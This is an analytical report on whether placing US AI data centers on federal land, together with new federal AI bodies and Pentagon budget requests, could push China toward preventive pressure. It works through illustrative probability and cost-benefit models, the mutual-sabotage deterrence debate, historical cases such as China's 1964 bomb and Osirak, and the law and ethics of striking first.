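On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task force* (2026), he had said he would model it on the Space Force. As announced, however, the new Force is a committee, while the Space Force is a military branch with its own troops, satellites and budget.

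The Force's other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026). The members are to review AI risks and how the government learns of hacks and other incidents, and to recommend better responses under existing legal powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. They have 120 days to report, or until about February 1, 2027. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says the Force won't be an AI research laboratory.

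A foreign analyst would still notice that Trump chose his intelligence chief, Clayton, for the job, and that Clayton's first public comment was "The risk of not being first is high." Clayton's lack of a technology background is no reason to dismiss him, since Groves, who led the Manhattan Project, was an engineer and not a physicist. But Groves had factories, laboratories and more than 100,000 workers, while Clayton's task is to write a report.

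### The Pentagon's own data centers

The best reason to suspect a state program is a Pentagon budget request that is separate from both Genesis and the leases. The Pentagon requested $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal" in its fiscal 2027 budget, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. The money would buy AI supercomputers and hardened data centers at several sites, secure enough for the most sensitive intelligence. A Pentagon official called it "foundational, government-owned AI infrastructure" that would also serve the rest of the federal government.

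The wider request for government-owned AI infrastructure comes to $46 billion, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* describes a budget line called "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure". The $46 billion and $4.2 billion probably overlap, so adding them could count some money twice. The $46 billion is more than the Manhattan Project cost at today's prices.

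If Congress paid for all this, the result would match the Manhattan Project on ownership and, in large part, on secrecy and exclusive government use, but not on the goal. The Pentagon needs secure machines to run the commercial models it is trying to bring into battle management, threat detection and supply chains. Machines that run models can usually train them too, however, and a foreign analyst couldn't tell from a budget document which use the Pentagon intended. Officials in Beijing would have more reason to worry about this than about a commercial lease at Fort Bliss.

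The plan's funding was in serious doubt by late November. The Pentagon had counted on a $350 billion reconciliation bill, which can pass the Senate by a simple majority. *'A terrible risk'* (Novelly, 2026) reports that Senate appropriators were already doubtful in June. In November they moved nearly $69 billion of the requests into the ordinary budget, but it is unclear whether that includes any of the AI infrastructure. Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the defense appropriations panel, said that Congress was out of time for reconciliation. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*, a defense industry newsletter, reports that Democrats won both chambers in the midterms and that analysts think the bill is unlikely to pass once the new Congress meets in January.

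### How far the leases should move an observer

A worked example shows how little the leases prove. All of its numbers are illustrative.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that the United States has a secret state AGI program. She thinks the government would be 80% likely to lease federal land for data centers if it had such a program, and 50% likely if it didn't, because companies want land and electricity anyway. Out of 1,000 imaginary cases, 50 have a program, and the government leases land in 40 of them. It also leases land in 475 of the 950 cases without a program. Only 40 of the 515 cases with leases have a program, so seeing the leases should raise her estimate from 5% to about 8%.

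Now suppose she sees a sign that is ten times as likely if a program exists, say 40% likely with one and 4% likely without. She would see it in 20 of the 50 cases with a program and 38 of the 950 without. A program exists in 20 of those 58 cases, so the sign raises her estimate from 5% to about 34%.

The 80% figure favors the suspicious reading. Officials hiding a program might avoid commercial tenants and civilian construction crews. If that made leases only 40% likely, seeing them would lower her estimate to about 4%. She could also go wrong by counting the same evidence more than once. If she treated the Energy Department, Air Force and Army leases as three independent clues, each 80% likely if there is a program and 50% likely if there isn't, her estimate would rise to about 18%. But the three agencies are largely following one policy, so the second and third sets of leases add little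 evidence.

### Signs that would tell the difference

The most useful signs of a state AGI program are things a government would often do if it had one and seldom do otherwise, though each has some innocent explanation.

| Sign | Visible from abroad? | Innocent explanation | Public position, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government takes custody of the best models' weights | Hardly, without spies or a leak | Protection from theft | No known case; Energy Department plans to publish weights of its own science models |
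| Companies stop selling their best models | Yes, almost at once | Safety problems or high costs | Commercial sales continue |
| Leading researchers move to government work or stop publishing | Yes, over months | Commercial secrecy | No known mass move |
| Government gives AI developers first call on chips | Partly, as other buyers' orders slip | Preparation for war | Proposed by the US-China commission in 2024 |
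| Government builds large AI sites with no commercial tenants | Buildings and power supply, yes; the work inside, no | Ordinary military computing | Pentagon request, not funded |
| Very large secret spending on AI | Partly, through budget totals and chip purchases | Other classified work | Unknown |

An observer would probably learn most from who holds the model weights. Whoever has the only copies decides who can use the model, and a company that lost them to the state would in effect be working for it. Custody of the weights is also the easiest of these signs to hide, because a trained model fits on a small stack of disks. An end to commercial sales would be easy to notice, since customers around the world would lose access.

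In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing research on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans and British must be working on a bomb. A similar drop in published AI research would be weaker evidence of a secret program now, because AI companies already keep much of their research from competitors.

Not seeing a sign is weaker evidence than seeing one. If the analyst looked for the sign that is 40% likely with a program and 4% likely without one, and didn't find it, her estimate would fall only from 5% to about 3%. A careful government would also make signs harder to find, for example by letting companies go on selling their older models to foreign customers, who would notice nothing, while it kept the newest for itself.

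## When does fear of a rival's AGI program lead a state to act first?

A government that suspects a rival of building AGI can wait, try to catch up, or try to slow the rival down. Slowing a rival before it becomes dangerous is preventive action, while pre-emptive action responds to an attack that seems imminent. *Striking First* (RAND, 2006) examined both, after the September 11 attacks had made them central to American policy. People often call sabotage of AI projects "pre-emptive", but they nearly always mean preventive, since an unfinished model doesn't pose an imminent threat of attack.

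A state can put diplomatic or economic pressure on a rival's program, for example through export controls and sanctions. It can also use cyberattacks, sabotage, violence against researchers or military strikes. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), RAND political scientist Karl Mueller counts only armed force and related means such as cyberattacks as preventive attacks. His definition excludes export controls, although a government can use them for the same purpose.

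### Why a promise may not be enough

If the country in the lead expects to become dominant, it can't easily guarantee that it won't abuse its new power later, even though both sides might be better off if everyone believed such a promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon of Stanford gave the standard account in a 1995 article on why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a deal would.

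In an example with invented numbers, a leader and a laggard are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 in a war, whoever won. Today each has a 50% chance of winning, so the laggard can expect 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting. Once the leader has pulled ahead, its chance of winning rises to 90%. The laggard can then expect 10 − 10 = 0 from a war and the leader 90 − 10 = 80, so the leader will never have to concede more than 20.

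The leader would promise the laggard 45 forever, which both would prefer to war. But once the leader is stronger, it will have no reason to keep that promise. The laggard therefore fights, because it gets 40 from fighting now and at most 20 from waiting.

A decisive strategic advantage would make this problem about as bad as it can get. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would constrain it once it had that advantage, because international pressure would no longer work on it. He considers the unusual remedy of training the leading AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a replacement without that rule. He doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit on itself, and a foreign government would also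 have to trust that the training had worked.

The laggard's fears may still be exaggerated. Delaney points out that a state able to defeat any rival could still lose trade by doing so, or lose a city if some of the rival's nuclear weapons survived. The leader's promise of restraint is more believable when the leader has little to gain by breaking it. Mueller adds that rewards for restraint work best when they continue over time and stop if either side misbehaves.

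### A condition for acting

Fear alone doesn't make action worthwhile. A simple model needs four quantities:

- *q* is the state's belief, between 0 and 1, that the project will give its rival a decisive advantage.
- *L* is the loss the state would suffer if that happened.
- *s* is the chance that acting would stop the project.
- *C* is the cost of acting, including retaliation.

If the state waits, its expected loss is *q* × *L*. If it acts, it pays *C* and its remaining expected loss is *q* × (1 − *s*) × *L*. Acting is therefore better than waiting when

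*q* × *s* × *L* > *C*.

The numbers here are illustrative. Let *L* be 1,000, *s* be 0.4 and *C* be 50. A government that puts *q* at 0.3 expects to avoid a loss of 120 by acting, which is more than *C*. At 0.05 it expects to avoid a loss of only 20, so it should wait. The break-even value of *q* is 0.125.

That threshold is harder to reach than it looks, because *q* is the probability a government assigns to the rival trying to build AGI, succeeding, and gaining dominance as a result. A government that gave each of these a 50% chance, given the ones before it, would put *q* at 0.125.

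Most of *C* comes from the risk of war. A 5% chance of a war with a loss of 1,000 would account for all 50. If the chance were 15%, *C* would be 150, and even the government that put *q* at 0.3 should hold back.

A state also has more than one way to act. Suppose a milder measure, such as an export control, costs 2 but has only a 10% chance of stopping the project. It is worth taking even at *q* = 0.05, where it avoids an expected loss of 5. The drastic measure is better than the export control only when *q* passes 0.16. Between 0.125 and 0.16, it is better than waiting but worse than the export control, so passing the test isn't enough to make force the sensible choice.

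### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that the condition for sabotage already holds between the great powers. It calls the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the nuclear age. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

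Their argument begins with the claim that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate everyone else. A state that built it and lost control would also endanger everyone else, so rivals have reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails. They can follow its progress through espionage and disrupt it fairly easily, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. A government considering a bid for dominance should expect rivals to disable its project, and so should hold back. The stalemate then gives both sides time and a reason to negotiate.

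They think *q* and *L* are large, *s* is high and *C* is low enough to meet the condition. They predict that states will behave this way, and recommend that states make the arrangement more stable. Someone could accept the prediction and still dislike the recommendation.

Delaney tests the prediction by breaking it into three claims, with the United States as leader and China as the state that fears it. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would take action that delayed American AI by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%.

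These probabilities are one researcher's judgments, and small changes to each add up quickly. If each claim had a 50% probability, the combined probability would be 12.5%. Delaney also treats the claims as largely independent, although he notes that China would be less likely to act if it expected the United States to escalate. His first two figures imply a 42% chance of serious interference, which is high because it covers cyberattacks and deniable sabotage as well as missiles.

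### Where the critics think it breaks

Critics object that nobody knows what would trigger an attack on a rival's AI project. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, says that mutual assured destruction had a clear red line, a nuclear attack. An AI project has no equivalent. The usual candidate is the point at which AI systems speed up their own development, but that could happen gradually. Delaney suggests that a front-runner could keep adding chips and lengthening its training runs without taking a step big enough to provoke a response.

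The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that fears superintelligence would cause human extinction, published *Refining MAIM* in 2025. The paper states that a threat to attack works only if outsiders can see and interrupt some level of progress, and if interrupting it would prevent smarter-than-human AI. The threat fails if the visible signs come too late, but a state that attacks on early signs will be acting on weak evidence.

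Hendrycks and Khoja defend the idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway once they saw a project as an imminent threat to their survival. Pointing out the dangers of such a standoff wouldn't prevent it, they argue, so it is more useful to work on making it stable.

Delaney, who drew on their reply as well as the critics, sets out the case for deterrence without a clear red line. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, and that uncertainty makes it more careful. A state could also start with minor interference and escalate, so that its rival learns where the limits are. This is a reasonable answer for a slow contest, but it works less well if AI progress suddenly speeds up, because the state making the threats might run out of time before its rival understood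 them.

Critics also doubt that sabotage would work. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A determined leader could also protect its data centers or train models across many sites. Delaney gives the counterargument that frontier computing is still concentrated in fairly few places, and that protecting it would take time and money, which would help a rival catch up. Iran's strikes in the Gulf support both sides a little, because they disabled much of Amazon's capacity there but most customers resumed work in other regions.

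A state may have to repeat even successful sabotage, because its rival can rebuild a damaged data center and the researchers keep their knowledge. If the state had to act four times, losing 50 each time, to get the same 40% chance of stopping the project, it would lose 200 in total, well above the 120 it hoped to save. Its rival would also learn from each attempt and grow angrier. The best reply is that a delay can be enough if the two sides use it to reach an agreement, as Hendrycks and his coauthors hope they will.

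Critics worry most about escalation. The milder forms of interference are familiar, but a direct attack on a nuclear power's territory could start a war far worse than losing the AGI race. MAIM's defenders answer that states would start with steps well short of military force, leaving time for talks. If so, the steps states are most willing to take are also the least likely to stop a well-protected project. MAIM is therefore more convincing as a prediction that states will spy and interfere covertly than as a guarantee that no state will race.

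### Four variables and a low estimate

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) starts from the history of preventive war rather than from the technology. Its framework has four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430* from the later version of the paper. The table matches each variable to the condition above.

| Variable | Raises the pressure to attack | Lowers it | Part of the condition |
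|---|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | Large, fast and lasting | AI spreads slowly, so rivals have time to catch up | *q* and *L* |
| Effectiveness of preventive action | A few vital sites | Dispersed, protected and duplicated sites | *s* |
| Cost of preventive action | A limited attack seems possible | Likely escalation to general war | *C* |
| How inevitable conflict seems | Leaders expect war or extreme demands from a stronger rival | Leaders expect to live with a stronger rival | *L* |

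The first variable covers how powerful AGI would be, how suddenly the advantage would arrive and how long it would last. An enormous but gradual change gives a rival time to adapt, and a sudden advantage that disappears within a year may not be worth a war. Pressure to act first is greatest when leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military gains, and think whoever builds AGI first will stay ahead.

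The effectiveness and downsides of acting first depend on the kind of action. A small covert operation has few downsides but may achieve little, while a large attack might work but could bring on the disaster it was meant to prevent. The fourth variable explains why Britain doesn't plan preventive attacks on American AI companies. Britain might lose influence to an American AGI, but it doesn't expect the United States to destroy it.

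Leaders would need to hold several of these beliefs at once before they "might roll the iron dice", in the paper's words. Even a leader who fully believed in AGI might decide that an attack would fail or start a nuclear war. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, leaves out this half of the framework when he concludes that the future of conflict over AI probably depends on whether leaders take AGI seriously.

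Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and judged war unlikely in absolute terms. They thought a state would be more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the later version, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks.

The finding about monopolies makes sense because a state that already has AGI can see how useful it is, while a laggard, though it has more to fear, has to guess what AGI will do. The state with AGI may also be able to use it to make an attack cheaper or more effective. In the condition, *q* and *s* could both rise for that state while *C* fell.

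The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the think tank that Kankan News accused of proposing strikes, published *Superpowers and AGI* in 2026. The paper recommends that Washington simulate a crisis to work out under what circumstances and how it might try to block a Chinese AGI. It also advises Washington to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. A state that expects theft to work has less reason to attack.

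### Nuclear weapons, and what leaders believe about AGI

In his chapter of the RAND and Perry World House volume, Fearon challenges the premise that AGI would bring a decisive military advantage. He argues that AGI wouldn't let a country safely invade a nuclear power. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade.

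To escape that problem, a country with AGI would need to either destroy all its enemy's nuclear weapons in one attack or stop every weapon the enemy sent. A disarming attack would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse together under real conditions. Even a near-perfect missile defense would leave the enemy other ways to deliver a bomb, and the enemy would start preparing them as soon as it became worried.

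If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons weaken the case for preventive attack because they reduce what a nuclear state stands to lose if its rival gets AGI, and make it more dangerous to attack a nuclear-armed rival. He concludes that fear of a rival getting AGI first doesn't justify an intensive arms race or preventive attacks. He worries more about AGI helping individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons, and about propaganda that destroys public trust.

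His argument has limits, some of which he acknowledges. He admits that it fails if AGI can control the minds of leaders or whole populations, which he considers fanciful. States might also make their nuclear forces more dangerous while trying to protect them. The argument deals mainly with conquest and coercion, so a government that feared economic collapse at home or an AI that escaped everyone's control would still have reason to worry.

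Mueller notes that peace depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI, and they could start a war over a capability that turned out to be impossible. He therefore advises the state that is ahead not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces. He recognizes that governments have little control over this, because AI companies raise money by making large claims.

For a preventive war to happen, in his account, leaders need a motive and deterrence also has to fail. He describes three ways to strengthen deterrence, each of which affects a different part of the condition:

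- A country can protect its AI projects, which lowers an attacker's chance of success.
- It can threaten to retaliate, which raises the attacker's cost. This works poorly against covert attacks, because the victim has to know whom to blame.
- It can reassure its rival by sharing technology or being open about its work, which makes the future look less frightening.

These approaches can conflict. Shielding data centers from attack makes a country harder to threaten, which may alarm a rival that was relying on that threat. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) prefer resilience to either winning the race or slowing it down. Resilience makes sense if most of the danger comes from attacks that look easy, but it does less to reassure a rival whose main worry is what the resilient country will do once it wins.

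In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a national race to superintelligence would give a rival government strong reason to stop it by force, because the rival would understand that the winner would gain decisive military power. People who want such a race usually share the premises that superintelligence would bring this power and that governments will understand this. Katzke and Futerman add that racing makes developers more likely to lose control of the AI, and that a winner with so much power could undermine its own democracy.

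One argument is that rival states face a trust problem. Each would prefer mutual restraint to a race but would rather race than hold back alone, so reliable ways to check on each other could solve the problem. This argument works well against someone who believes that AGI would give decisive power and that rivals would recognize this in time, but less well against someone who expects the rival to notice too late.

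### China's bomb, 1963–64

The United States once considered stopping China's nuclear weapons program, which it thought might change the balance of power. President John F. Kennedy regarded a nuclear-armed China as intolerable. In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the program or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. The historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson showed in 2000, from declassified records, that American officials also studied covert operations and air strikes.

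Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued for restraint because he thought a few Chinese bombs would barely change the military balance. The United States had thousands of weapons, he reasoned, and Beijing had good reason to be cautious. He also doubted that American intelligence had found all the important sites. He expected that an attack would probably delay China by only a few years, and that striking without provocation would do the United States serious political harm.

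On September 15, 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a nuclear bomb than launch an unprovoked attack at that time. They left open the possibility of acting if war broke out for other reasons, and of working with the Soviet Union. China tested its first bomb on October 16.

The condition fits this decision well. Planners had revised *L* downward, *s* was low and *C* was high. Their doubts about the intelligence were also justified. In late August, American analysts had judged that the test probably wouldn't come before the end of the year, and they had expected a plutonium bomb, but China was building a uranium one. President Richard Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years after the test, which would have been hard to predict from Kennedy's fears.

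### Osirak, 1981

On June 7, 1981, by contrast, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad that was close to starting up. Israel had already tried diplomacy, and many people suspected it of earlier sabotage. Iran, then at war with Iraq, had bombed the site the previous September without destroying the reactor.

Prime Minister Menachem Begin saw an Iraqi bomb as a threat to Israel's existence, so he put *L* extremely high. The reactor was a single visible building, so *s* also looked high. Iraq was busy fighting Iran and had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Israel also had a deadline, because bombing the reactor once it was running could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

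The raid destroyed its target but may have failed to hold back Iraq's weapons program. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq's nuclear work had been drifting and that the raid prompted Saddam Hussein to start a larger, secret weapons program. Others think that Osirak would have given Iraq a quicker route to a bomb, so the raid caused a useful delay. Either way, Iraq's program was well advanced when the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended it. A state will overestimate *s* if it assumes that destroying a building ends the project.

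A frontier AI program in a nuclear-armed country would have more in common with China's nuclear program in 1964 than with Iraq's Osirak reactor. It would probably be spread across several sites, rivals would probably have uncertain intelligence about it, and the country could retaliate. But in both historical cases, leaders knew what an atomic bomb could do. Nobody has seen what AGI could do. Leaders might react to that uncertainty by waiting for proof or by assuming the worst, and the two nuclear cases can't show which is more likely.

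### What the law allows

The United Nations Charter forbids the threat or use of force against another state, except in self-defense "if an armed attack occurs" or when the Security Council authorizes force. Many lawyers also accept self-defense against an imminent attack. They often cite the test that the American statesman Daniel Webster set out after British forces destroyed an American steamer, the *Caroline*, in 1837. Webster said that the need for self-defense had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

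Preventive force fails that test almost by definition. A United Nations panel concluded in 2004 that a state facing a more distant threat should take its evidence to the Security Council, which can authorize action if persuaded. Mueller also notes that preventive war is usually illegal, though pre-emptive war may be legal. In its 2002 security strategy, the United States claimed more freedom to strike early, but most governments did not accept the claim.

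Israel justified the Osirak raid as self-defense. On June 19, 1981, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which condemned the attack as a "clear violation of the Charter of the United Nations". The Council said that Iraq was entitled to redress and called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to international inspection, but it imposed no sanctions. The United States said it voted in favor because Israel hadn't exhausted peaceful means, which left some room for a future attacker to argue that it had exhausted them.

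A strike on an AGI project would have a weaker legal basis than the Osirak raid, because Iraq had at least promised in a treaty not to build nuclear weapons, while no treaty forbids building AGI. A government that publicly adopted MAIM's military options as policy could also be making an illegal threat, since the International Court of Justice said in a 1996 opinion that if a use of force would be unlawful, so is a stated readiness to use it.

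Milder pressure is easier to defend legally. States can generally refuse to sell each other chips, subject to their trade agreements. Many governments treat a cyberattack as a use of force if its effects are comparable to those of a physical attack, and a less damaging one may still violate the victim's sovereignty. Sabotage that amounts to an armed attack gives the victim a right to self-defense, which makes escalation easier to justify.

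### What would justify acting first

The condition can help predict when a state will act, but it can't show that acting would be right. It counts only the state's own losses, leaving out harm to workers in the data center and deaths if the conflict spread. It also relies on the state's beliefs, even if they are wrong, so a paranoid leader with a *q* of 0.9 would easily meet it.

The philosopher Michael Walzer offered a stricter standard in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He permits a first strike when the other side has shown a clear intent to do harm, is actively preparing to do it, and has made waiting much more dangerous. He rejects wars fought only to preserve a balance of power. By that standard, a government may not attack because it would lose its place among the great powers if a rival built AGI. It would have a better case if it had good evidence that the rival planned to destroy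 it with AGI.

The danger that an AI might escape control is different because it would harm everyone, including the country that built it. That strengthens the case for stopping a rival's project, but only for a state that also stops its own. A government that sabotaged its rival's AI while racing to build the same technology would be protecting its position, even if it claimed to be protecting humanity. Delaney thinks a state worried enough to sabotage a rival would probably also accept limits on itself in return for a slowdown, and its willingness to do so would be a fair test of its sincerity.

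It also matters whether the two sides agreed on rules beforehand. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, called for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would be willing to bomb an illegal data center. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argues in Kreps and colleagues that coalition threats to enforce well-defined safety standards differ from a strike that happens partly because no standards exist. An agreement would give everyone warning and a way to comply. It wouldn't by itself legalize an attack on a country outside it, and a nuclear-armed outsider could still retaliate.

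## Would compute on federal land push China toward preventive pressure?

Putting data centers on federal land probably won't push China toward force. It gives Beijing slightly more reason to suspect an American AGI program, but it also makes an attack riskier for China and perhaps less likely to work. Chinese leaders don't seem to expect AGI soon, although most of the evidence for that dates from 2025 or earlier. If the sites do change China's behavior, China is more likely to increase its AI spending, spying or hacking than to attack.

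### Do China's leaders expect AGI?

In early 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, published an imaginary debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. The Believer points out that in spring 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, called for developing 通用人工智能, the usual Chinese term for AGI. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi Jinping on AI, wrote in the party's main newspaper that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI. The founder of DeepSeek, who says his company's goal is AGI, had met both Xi and the premier.

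The Skeptic replies that a couple of months after the meeting, the same newspaper defined the Politburo's phrase as systems that can do several kinds of task. When the industry ministry then offered funding for "AGI", it wanted data centers with 1,024 chips by 2025, about a hundredth the size of the largest American clusters at the time. It listed AGI alongside humanoid robots and the metaverse. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who oversees science policy, said that China would not "blindly follow trends". The Believer dismisses his statement as diplomacy, which it may be, but the ministry's chip target is harder to discount.

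The anonymous author judged that the Skeptic had the better case, especially about the government, but warned that this could change. Signs of a change would be a new tone in official statements and a radical concentration of resources by the state or big investors. The state-run network of data centers that China reportedly plans might count as such a concentration, though nothing published about it mentions AGI.

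Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers saw current methods as a promising step toward AGI but probably an inadequate one. They also found it unclear whether the top leaders even wanted AGI as people usually define it. Beijing's priority, in their account, was to get existing AI into factories and offices and so move the economy away from cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke favor cooperation with China on AI risks, and their reading of Beijing suits that case, but ChinaTalk's author reached much the same conclusion without arguing for any policy.

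Song-Chun Zhu, a dean at Peking University and a member of China's national political advisory body, thinks Americans have oversold the importance of computing power. In an interview reported in *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025), he called the contest over artificial general intelligence (通用人工智能) a struggle to control the narrative. He said the United States has weakened other countries' confidence and drawn the world's capital to its own technology companies by presenting data, chips and computing power as barriers that nobody else can cross. He wants China to follow its own path, with less data and better algorithms.

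The English translation of Zhu's interview uses "general purpose AI" for the Chinese term because Chinese writers usually mean broadly capable AI by it. But Zhu uses the term for an AI that could take on unlimited tasks, notice for itself what needs doing and make decisions from its own values. He therefore takes something like AGI seriously, but he doubts that huge data centers are the way to get it. Anyone in Beijing who agrees with him has little reason to attack American data centers, since destroying them wouldn't remove what matters for building AGI.

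Some evidence from 2026 suggests that attitudes are shifting. CNAS concluded in August that AGI was moving up Beijing's list of AI priorities, although China's AI community did not yet treat it as a guiding goal the way Silicon Valley does. In *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, a New York Times podcast episode, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that the two countries' goals for AI are so different that it is hard to call the contest a race. All of these are outsiders' readings of public material, and Xi's own view could differ or change quickly.

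Chinese military researchers may also care less than American lawyers do about who owns a data center. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how they reacted to AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. AlphaGo's developer, DeepMind, is a British company, but the Chinese researchers repeatedly treated its achievement as an extension of American state power because it belongs to Google's parent. If they still think this way, they would learn little from a private data center's move onto an Army base, because they would already have counted it as American power.

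### A state project might make China speed up

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, spent two weeks in China in late 2024, around the time that the US-China commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program". He asked people there what might make Beijing take AGI more seriously, and most didn't know. One suggestion was that a high-profile AI project led by the American state would do so fastest, especially if it openly aimed at American dominance. Todd concluded that calls for such a project could easily be self-defeating, because the United States might keep its lead longer if China stayed uninterested.

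This evidence is weak because it comes from informal conversations Todd had with people he could meet on a short visit. The idea came up as one suggestion, while many people just shrugged. People who talk to a visiting foreigner about AGI are probably more interested in it than the average official, and those he spoke to were guessing about their own government.

The suggestion is still plausible, but it concerns China trying to catch up rather than resorting to sabotage. It also depends more on publicity than on construction. A lease at Dugway Proving Ground would attract little attention in Beijing by itself, but a cabinet secretary calling the sites part of the next Manhattan Project, or a president renaming the field "Super Intelligence", is closer to what Todd's contact described.

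Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments on AI. Persuading leaders that powerful AI will transform the world may also create the beliefs that make a preventive attack more likely, but saying nothing will leave leaders unprepared. Todd advised keeping quiet, which would be hard now that the Energy Department advertises its sites.

### Who says that China would attack?

Searches of open sources found no Chinese scholar responding to MAIM and no Chinese author calling for preventive pressure on American compute. As with Genesis, this absence is weak evidence about secret planning. It is slightly better evidence about scholars, since they could discuss MAIM as a theory without recommending anything.

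The predictions that China would act come from Western writers. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* suggests that Chinese leaders "might calculate" that a limited conventional attack, or even a small nuclear one, could disrupt an American project without provoking full nuclear retaliation. It adds that Washington couldn't hide the project, because rivals would notice its electricity use and the movements of well-known researchers.

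The point about visibility is sound, and the federal sites are even more visible because the government announces them. The rest is an American argument about what a Chinese leader could think. A leader who ordered a nuclear strike on American soil and counted on a mild response would be taking an extraordinary gamble, and the Chinese writing on Genesis and American AI policy contains no hint of such a gamble.

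Delaney, who put the chance of serious Chinese interference at 42%, assumes that China would see what was coming. He thinks Beijing would probably have time to notice and respond if AI took months or years to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. But a leap from something like a new algorithm could take China by surprise. In that case the data centers on federal land would matter even less, because the decisive advance would have come from software before other countries reacted to the buildings.

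### What siting does to the calculation

A state gains by acting first when *q* × *s* × *L* is greater than *C*. For China, *q* is the probability it assigns to a decisive American program, *s* is the chance that acting would stop the program, *L* is the loss it would avoid by stopping it, and *C* is what it would lose by acting. Siting compute on federal land could change *q*, *s* and *C*. The numbers below are illustrative, and *L* is 1,000 throughout.

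| Case | *q* | *s* | *C* | Expected loss avoided | Worth acting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike on a private site | 0.05 | 0.4 | 50 | 20 | No |
| Federal site, only belief changes | 0.08 | 0.4 | 50 | 32 | No |
| Federal site, all three change | 0.08 | 0.3 | 100 | 24 | No |
| Federal site, plus a strong sign of a state program | 0.34 | 0.3 | 100 | 102 | Barely |
| Covert cyberattack on a private site | 0.05 | 0.2 | 15 | 10 | No |
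| Covert cyberattack on a federal site | 0.08 | 0.2 | 15 | 16 | Barely |

The rise in *q* from 0.05 to 0.08 comes from the earlier estimate of how much the leases should raise an analyst's probability that a secret state program exists. Using that estimate for *q* favors the case for acting, because it assumes that any such program would succeed and bring dominance. The estimate leaves out the chance that a company builds AGI without the state, but that risk is the same wherever the data center is located.

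The leases therefore do little to justify a strike. When all three numbers change, the attacker can expect a strike to avoid a loss of 24 but cause a loss of 100, which is a worse result than before. The value of *q* at which a strike breaks even rises from 0.125 to about 0.33.

The drop in *s* is the least certain of the three changes. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) describes data centers as protected against intruders but not against drones and missiles. A base has guards, but they don't stop drones, missiles or hackers. The Air Force also prefers to move its fences to leave the data centers outside the secure area, which removes part of the benefit. The Army's demand for backup power probably helps more, since a site that can run for 14 days without the grid is harder to disable by attacking a substation. Even if *s* didn't fall at all, a strike would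 avoid an expected loss of 32, which is still less than the 100 needed to justify it.

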